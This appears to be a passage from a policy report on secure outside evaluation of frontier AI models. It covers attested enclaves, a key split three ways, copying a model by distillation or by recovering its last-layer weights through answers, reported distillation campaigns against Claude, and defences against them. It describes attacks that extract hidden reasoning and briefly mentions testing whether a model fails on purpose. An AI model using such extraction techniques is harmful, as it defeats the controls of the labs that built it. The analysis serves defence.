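A neutral data centre with guards, locked racks and cameras protects both of them better. An attacker there has to be someone like a technician, or a supplier who tampered with a memory module before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention access compelled by law enforcement, which a locked rack won't prevent.

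Guarding a machine doesn't help if the key service accepts reports from anywhere. An attacker could buy a secondhand server, extract its signing key at home and use it to impersonate the guarded machine. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest that users accept only particular processors known to be in secure places, and some blockchain projects are building such systems. A lab could easily do the same, since it would need to list only a few dozen chips for an evaluation. But somebody has to inspect the site, record the chips and notice if one leaves.

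The data also has to reach the right machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common method for adding attestation to encrypted internet connections. The method checks the server's software but not its location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection. An evaluator could verify a genuine enclave and then send her questions to a different computer.

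### Who approves the program?

Even if the hardware works perfectly, attestation shows only which program ran. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". Someone still has to read the code and decide whether it enforces the agreement, for example whether a limit of 50 results also covers error messages.

This brings back the recursive oversight problem. Bluemke and colleagues argue that technical tools can overcome it, because an auditor can verify that a test ran correctly while learning nothing except the result. This is an improvement because the auditor has much less to leak. But the tools don't determine who chooses the test or who may approve the next version of the program, and anyone with the authority to approve it can approve a program that leaks.

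If the lab alone has the authority to approve programs, it can respond quickly to a security flaw, but it can also stop approving them when a study starts to look embarrassing.

A neutral body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, could approve programs without seeing the weights or the test questions. It has less reason to favour either side, but a single bribed employee or stolen password could expose both the weights and the questions. It may also lack the staff to review complicated code, and would then probably rely on the lab's explanation of what the code does.

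Bluemke and colleagues suggest splitting control of an especially sensitive model among several parties, such as funding bodies or groups that protect vulnerable people. Researchers could then use the model only when several of these parties approved.

### A key in three parts

Suppose the lab, the evaluator and a neutral body each hold a share of the decryption key, and any two shares are enough to rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. If the key is 7, draw a straight line that has height 7 at position 0 and rises by 20 at every step. The lab's share is the height at position 1, which is 27. The evaluator's is 47 and the neutral body's is 67. The lab and the evaluator can subtract to find the slope, 47 − 27 = 20, and step back to the key, 27 − 20 = 7. One share alone is useless, because a line through a single point could have started at any height.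 (As in the earlier example of splitting a weight, the arithmetic wraps round at 101, so the size of a share gives no hint.)

Normally, each party would check the enclave's report itself and then send its share only to the enclave. Each pair can do this without the third:

| Pair | What they can do together | What they could do if they colluded |
|---|---|---|
| Lab and evaluator | Run an ordinary study | Agree on an easy test, or drop a safeguard the neutral body wanted |
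| Lab and neutral body | Run the model for another evaluator | Read the first evaluator's questions, if the same key protects them |
| Evaluator and neutral body | Run a study the lab opposes | Rebuild the key outside the enclave and decrypt the weights |

The evaluator can avoid the second kind of collusion by encrypting her questions with a separate key that only she controls. The lab has no such protection against the other two kinds, although the scheme doesn't limit what the lab does with its own readable copy of the weights.

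The lab could block a critical study by refusing to supply the encrypted weights, or by switching off the server if it is in the lab's building. Withholding its share of the key would not block the study, because the other two shares are enough. To rule out a block, the lab would have to hand over the encrypted file and the software before the study starts. The evaluator and the neutral body would then have the file and enough shares to decrypt it, so the lab would have to trust them not to collude. Requiring all three shares would prevent those two from stealing the weights, but it would give the lab a veto over the study.

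A better arrangement would require all three parties to approve a program but let any two start a study that uses an approved program. The parties would hold votes instead of readable shares, and a key service in its own enclave would count the votes. The lab could then reject a program that exports weights, but once it had accepted a general testing program, it couldn't stop the other two from using it to ask uncomfortable questions. This arrangement would again depend on hardware, since anyone who broke into the key service's enclave could take the key without a vote. The machine running the key service should therefore be in a guarded building too.

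Sharing control also protects against theft by outsiders. If each party has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, a key held by one party has a 5 per cent chance of theft. The chance that a thief gets at least two shares out of three is about 0.7 per cent. If a study needed all three shares and each party had a 5 per cent chance of mislaying its own, the chance of losing access altogether would be about 14 per cent. (The 5 per cent is invented, and the sums assume that the losses are independent. If all three parties store their shares with the same cloud company, they aren't.)

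A lab is unlikely to voluntarily give up its veto over its newest model. It might accept a weaker rule that lets it refuse but requires the neutral body to publish the refusal, though governments could demand more.

### What revocation can't undo

The parties can end a study by refusing the program's next request for permission to continue. Under joint control, they must decide in advance who can refuse. If the lab can stop a study alone, it regains its veto. If stopping takes two votes, a suspected thief may be able to continue while the lab persuades another party to act. A sensible compromise would let any party pause a study for, say, two days, but require two parties to end it.

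Revocation affects only future use of the model, so an evaluator keeps the answers she has already collected. Revocation can disable a fine-tuned version that stayed encrypted inside the enclave, but not one that the program let her export. It also has no effect on someone who used a forged attestation report to get readable weights.

A manufacturer can revoke a chip's certificate when it learns that the signing key has been stolen, and the lab's key service can then refuse that chip. NVIDIA runs a service that lets users check whether its certificates are still valid. But a careful thief leaves the machine working normally, so the manufacturer may never learn of the theft. In the DDRop demonstration, the team copied a victim's memory and then restored the original data, so the victim saw no sign of tampering.

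### Doing without trusted hardware

Secure multi-party computation would remove the dependence on chip makers by splitting the weights, instead of a key, among the parties. Parties with enough shares could still collude to reconstruct the weights.

The main problem with secure multi-party computation is delay. Trask and colleagues explain that it takes less calculation than working directly on encrypted data but far more communication. Suppose a model has 80 layers, the parties must exchange messages 50 times per layer (a guess, since the real number depends on the model and the method), and each exchange between their data centres takes 10 milliseconds. One token then needs 4,000 exchanges, or 40 seconds. A 500-token answer would take more than five and a half hours, before counting calculation time, which is too slow for an evaluator who needs thousands of answers.

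Joint control of the key takes much less computation. A decryption key is typically only 32 bytes. The parties can split it, combine the shares inside an enclave once at the start of a study, and let the model run at nearly full speed. They still have to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the building, but no single party can open the model to a new user.

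## Can a model be copied through its answers?

An approved study has to produce results, no matter how many parties guard the decryption key. If the researcher takes the model's answers away with her, she can train another model on them.

### How distillation works

Distillation needs a teacher, which is the model somebody wants to copy, and a student, usually a smaller model whose weights they already have. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, set out the usual procedure:

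1. Collect prompts, for example 10,000 maths problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers.
3. Throw out the bad answers.
4. Train the student to predict the teacher's answers to the same prompts, one token at a time. Whenever the student gives the teacher's next token a low probability, the training adjusts the student's weights to raise it.

The student gets its own weights, which may be arranged quite differently from the teacher's but produce similar answers. It learns more if the teacher's answers include the reasoning, because it can then learn how to break a problem into steps. It also learns more from token probabilities than from the chosen words alone. If the teacher's answer is "cat", probabilities of 70 per cent for "cat", 25 per cent for "kitten" and almost nothing for "lorry" also show the student that "kitten" is a much better alternative than "lorry".

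An enclave doesn't prevent this kind of copying. It keeps the weights unreadable, but it releases the answers because the lab agreed to that, and the training happens later on another computer. A contract can forbid the researcher to train on the answers, but the hardware can't enforce that once the answers have left the enclave.

Differential privacy doesn't fit the problem either, because it protects single records, while distillation copies general behaviour. If a lab used it to train a model on a million patient letters, a student model copying that model would learn very little about any one patient. The student could still learn to write a good discharge letter, because that ability comes from many thousands of letters and doesn't depend on any one of them. If the lab added enough noise to hide the ability from a student, an evaluator couldn't see it either.

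### An output budget

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, so the file is 1 terabyte. The lab lets a researcher take out at most 10 million tokens a day. A token of English text is about four characters, or 4 bytes, so she can remove 40 megabytes a day. Even if she made the program send her the weights disguised as answers, copying them all would take 25,000 days, or about 68 years.

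The transfer would actually take longer, about 130 years, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry only about 17 bits, or roughly 2 bytes. Compressing the weights to half the size would halve the time.

Collecting answers for distillation is much quicker. Under the same cap, an evaluator could collect 150,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 150 million tokens in total, in 15 days. That is less than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose for black-box access. The set would take up 600 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of the weights.

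Unlike the weights, which would give her an exact copy of the model, the answers would give her only material for training an imperfect copy. Whether 150,000 exchanges are enough depends on which abilities she wants and how good her student model already is.

A lower cap gives only limited protection against distillation. At 1 million tokens a day, moving the weights would take nearly 700 years and collecting all 150,000 exchanges would take 150 days. But she could still collect 20,000 in 20 days, and researchers have run useful distillation experiments with 10,000 or fewer.

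The lab can cut the budget much further if the study needs only scores. The table of 50 whole numbers in the hosted probe experiment carries about 42 bytes, which is far too little to train a model on. But evaluators usually need some transcripts to check that the scores mean what they appear to and to support their findings.

### How good is the copy?

The quality of the copy varies widely by task. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) distilled a teacher with 7 billion parameters into a student with 3 billion. On school maths problems, the teacher got 87 per cent right and the student 57 per cent. On a harder set, the teacher got 62 per cent and the student 15 per cent. These scores may overstate what the student learned from the teacher, since it could presumably solve some of the problems beforehand.

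A narrow skill can transfer almost completely. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) describes a student model with 8 billion parameters that learned to predict which parts of a text readers pay attention to. It trained on 10,000 documents that five frontier models had scored. It kept about 90 per cent of the five models' combined advantage and matched the best of them, at a cost of a few hundredths of a cent per document. A student with 150 million parameters kept 63 per cent.

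A student model can also copy the surface of a skill better than its substance. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with under a billion parameters, trained to summarise text, closed 92 per cent of the gap to its teacher in summary length but only 12 per cent in faithfulness to the original text. On some of the logic tasks in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), at least one student did worse after distillation than before.

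A more capable student may have less to gain. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested one distillation method on students of four sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 4.3 percentage points on olympiad maths. The 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing, although it was solving only 48 per cent of the problems, and the 8-billion-parameter student lost a point. That is mildly reassuring for a lab whose rivals already have good models. But *Revisiting the Capacity Gap* also found that a much stronger teacher usually helped on the tasks where distillation worked at all, and an unreleased frontier model is as strong a teacher as anyone could get.

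All of these students were small. For frontier models, the main evidence comes from the labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the company's own finding that distillation can significantly improve a student's coding, reasoning and use of software tools. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even if the answers it learned from contained little about either subject. It gave no figures for either effect. If Anthropic is right, a lab couldn't make distillation safe just by keeping dangerous topics out of a researcher's transcripts.

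### Recovering actual weights

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour, but answers can also reveal some of the model's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first extraction of weights from commercial language models through their answers. The attack exploits the shape of a model's last layer, which turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

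Suppose the internal list has two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens. Every set of five scores is then a mixture of the same two patterns. After seeing two different sets, an observer can build all later ones by combining them, which shows that the internal list has two numbers. The observer can also work out the layer's weights from the patterns, except for an unknown transformation that mixes them.

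The method also worked on real models, which have thousands of internal numbers instead of two. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also found the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had given permission, and the team deleted the data afterwards.

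They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond a single layer, so it was far from stealing a whole model. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The problem isn't settled, though, because Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered an equivalent form of a small open model's output layer without seeing any token probabilities.

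The fixes have drawbacks for honest users. The cheapest version of the 2024 attack combined token probabilities with a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Researchers use that setting to keep a model's answers within a fixed format or to imitate fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggested blocking requests that use both features, which would take less away from honest users than removing either one. They also considered adding noise to the model's token scores, but this could make the model less useful.

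### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported further campaigns, and by then it had linked seven Chinese labs to new attacks. These are the largest figures it gave for individual companies:

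| Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
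| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have needed only about four hours to collect the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies mostly went through resellers that opened accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

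Some companies barely needed their own accounts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from services that quietly logged their users' conversations with Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. In June, Lawfare described a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba didn't reply to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian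 Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. He called distillation a widely used industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

Tian is right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method, which labs use to make cheaper versions of their own models. But that doesn't rebut the allegations about fake accounts and stolen keys.

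Anthropic has reasons to make the campaigns look serious, because it competes with these companies and supports US export controls against China. The NSA, CISA and FBI have since backed its main accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies may have relied partly on the labs' own data. The number of exchanges shows how much somebody collected, but not how much it improved their model.

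Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, while purchases of other people's conversations are much harder to stop. He also reports that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

### What carries over to approved researchers

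These campaigns came from fraudulent accounts, resellers and other companies' customers. None involved lab-approved outside researchers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. Restricting access therefore seems to help, though a careful user with approved access would be harder to notice than a company with thousands of fake accounts.

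Training a student model on another model's answers works the same way whoever collected them, but the answers an evaluator collects could be worth more than a customer's. Chinese labs worked hard to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning, whereas an evaluator may receive a model's raw chain of thought as part of the job. An evaluator may also have a version without safeguards, whose answers would teach a student model to comply with requests that the public model refuses. SenseTime's purchases suggest that an evaluator could find a buyer for such answers.

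The warning signs of copying are less useful for approved researchers. Anthropic noticed identical timing, shared payment methods and a huge number of similar prompts aimed at one ability. The first two signs involve several accounts, but an approved researcher has one account in her own name. Sending thousands of similar prompts about one ability is also an ordinary way to test a model.

### Six defences

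A lab can try to make distillation harder, or try to find out afterwards that it happened:

| Defence | Does it prevent copying? | What it costs honest research |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Only copying that needs more answers than the cap | Smaller studies |
| Query monitoring | No, but the lab can cut off a user it catches | Privacy, and false alarms |
| Hidden reasoning | Partly | Evidence about why a model gave its answer |
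| Watermarks | No, they detect it afterwards | Slightly altered answers, in most schemes |
| Fingerprints | No, they help trace it afterwards | Similar to watermarks |
| Distillation-resistant outputs | Partly | Accuracy, speed and readable reasoning |

### Limits and monitoring

Rate limits probably work better on approved researchers than on the public. A company can get around a per-account limit by opening another 5,000 accounts, but a researcher the lab knows by name can't easily do that. But evaluation and distillation need similar amounts of data. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, trained a student model on answers to 10,000 prompts, and Libon and colleagues used 5,231. An evaluator looking for a failure that happens once in a thousand answers needs about 3,000 attempts for that test alone. A cap low enough to prevent narrow distillation would therefore also prevent a lot of evaluation.

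Libon and colleagues separate the number of requests from the number of different prompts, because writing a good new prompt takes more effort than repeating an old one. A lab could also limit the two separately. An evaluator who asks 50 questions 1,000 times each learns a lot about how often the model fails, but her 50,000 answers would make a rather poor training set.

Monitoring had mixed results in the Claude campaigns. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. But Alibaba's operators switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first, and the company as a whole completed over 151 million exchanges. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against them together.

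For evaluators, false alarms are a bigger problem. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise labs to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, but an evaluator with 20 days to test a model would also fit that description. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 researchers have access and two are distilling. If the monitor flags 80 per cent of distillers and 5 per cent of honest researchers, it will flag about ten honest researchers and one or two distillers. The lab should ask flagged researchers what they are doing before suspending them.

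Monitoring also conflicts with private testing in an enclave, where the lab can't read the prompts. The approved program could cap the number of prompts, measure how repetitive they are, and report only that figure to the lab. This would catch crude attempts to collect answers for copying the model, but would miss someone who made her prompts look like a normal test.

Anthropic has also tightened its checks on education accounts and security research programmes, which people had exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Real students and researchers now have to provide more proof before they get access.

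### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic show ordinary users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text. Of the nine defences Jiang tested, only removing the reasoning did much to hinder copying. It cut the student model's score on a maths test from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, but caused no similar drop on code, probably because a finished program already shows most of the steps.

Jiang's defence was stricter than those the labs use because it removed all the working and returned only the final answer. An honest user with a maths problem would have received no explanation. Allouah and colleagues found that student models still learned something useful from the summaries that commercial models provide. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) showed that another model can fill the gaps with plausible reasoning, and that a student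 trained on this reasoning does much better than one trained on the summaries and answers alone.

People may also get the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic reported that one lab sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences blocked most of them, and the lab ran a larger attack using the techniques that worked.

Hiding a model's reasoning is the hardest of the six defences to combine with outside evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model failed a test on purpose has to read the reasoning it wrote before answering. The lab can reasonably hide that text from the public and show it to her, but she then holds the best distillation material the model produces. As a compromise, the lab could let her read and search all of it on the lab's machines and take away only the passages she needs for her report.

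Related restrictions also remove research tools. Users can no longer write the beginning of an answer for Anthropic's recent models, and since Fable 5.1 new API accounts can't edit what came before the model's reasoning in a longer conversation. Attackers used such edits to extract reasoning. Evaluators might use the same edits to test whether a model would behave differently without one earlier message, so the lab should make an exception for them.

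### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. For example, the lab's server could use a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary before each token and make the model slightly favour that half. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 500 would be marked, give or take 16. A count of 600 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Rewriting the text could weaken the watermark. If that halved the excess of marked tokens, a 1,000-token sample would have about 550 instead of the 500 expected by chance, which is suspicious but not conclusive. A 10,000-token sample would have about 5,500 instead of 5,000, give or take 50, so the lab could still be confident. A large training set is therefore easier to recognise than a single answer. A student model trained on it may also pick up the preference for marked tokens, in which case the lab can test the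 student's own text.

Fingerprinting gives each copy of a model its own hidden identifier, so that a lab can trace a leaked copy. A lab could similarly put a different secret pattern in the answers it gives each researcher. Access logs may show only that five people received a transcript, but these patterns could show whose copy somebody used to train a student model.

Neither method stops anyone from training a model, because, as *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) points out, both identify copying only after it has happened. The lab also needs access to the student model or its text, so it can test a rival's public chatbot but not a model that somebody runs privately. The methods are mainly useful as evidence for enforcing a contract, and a researcher who knows the lab could trace a copy to her has more reason to keep her promise.

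It's hard to tell how reliable watermarks would be in practice. Jiang left them out of *DistillGuard* and planned to test them later, so his comparison doesn't show how well they withstand attempts to remove them.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that most of these schemes also change the probabilities of the model's answers. This hardly matters to someone reading an essay, but it could matter a lot to a researcher measuring whether a model says "yes" one time in a thousand or two. The lab should tell her that a watermark is present and turn it off for such measurements.

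### Answers that teach badly

The most ambitious defence changes the answers so that people can still use them but a student model trained on them learns little. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, keeps a small model on the server as a stand-in for the student. Before the teacher produces each token, the method estimates which tokens would make the stand-in worse at the task if it trained on them, and makes the teacher more likely to choose those tokens.

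Allouah and colleagues tested this against two kinds of student. A passive student trained equally on every answer. An adaptive one gave more weight to the answers that seemed most useful for learning, without asking the teacher anything new. These are the results on school maths problems, along with those for their own cheaper method, which blends the teacher's choices with the stand-in's:

| Defence | Teacher's score | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
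|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Blended answers | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling seems to work very well against the passive student. It lowers the adaptive student's accuracy by about 5 points, but it also lowers the accuracy of the lab's own model by 5 points and makes that model take almost three times as long to answer.

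Libon and colleagues weakened the same defence with even simpler methods. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and deleting these recovered much of the lost learning. With twice as many requests, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings. A rate limit that left honest users enough requests to repeat questions the weakened teacher got wrong would often leave enough for the attacker too. When the API let the user supply the first word of each answer, using one fixed word and more requests undid nearly all the protection at every setting the researchers considered practical.

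Cruder changes to the answers do even less to prevent copying. Jiang had another model paraphrase every answer, and at the strongest setting the student scored 69.4 per cent on maths, slightly higher than the 67.8 per cent it scored with no defence. He also replaced 30 per cent of the answers with plausible wrong ones. The student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its maths and coding scores hardly changed. Deliberately giving that many wrong answers would also make it impossible to evaluate the model properly.

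These experiments used small models and mostly maths, so a defence might do better or worse on a frontier model. Still, they show that a lab should distrust any defence tested only against a passive student.

Damaged reasoning is a problem even when the final answers remain correct. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) observed in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that existing defences often leave broken sentences and chains of repetition in a model's reasoning. An evaluator might mistake these for a fault in the model, or miss a sign of deception among them. Allouah and colleagues' blended answers were easier to check than those from antidistillation sampling.

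Labs can limit the harm by changing answers only for people they suspect of copying the model. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a lightweight defence that does this, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic may already do something similar. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, which included a feature that adds descriptions of fake software tools to the model's instructions.

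Selective changes to answers are fine for most customers but could badly mislead an evaluator. Her traffic looks like distillation, so she is more likely than most customers to trigger the defence, and it works best if she doesn't notice. She could then publish a careful measurement of a model that the lab had secretly made worse. A lab should promise in its agreement never to alter an approved evaluator's answers without telling her. If she uses an attested enclave, she needn't rely entirely on that promise, because she can check that the approved program contains no code for altering answers and that its hash matches the one in the attestation.
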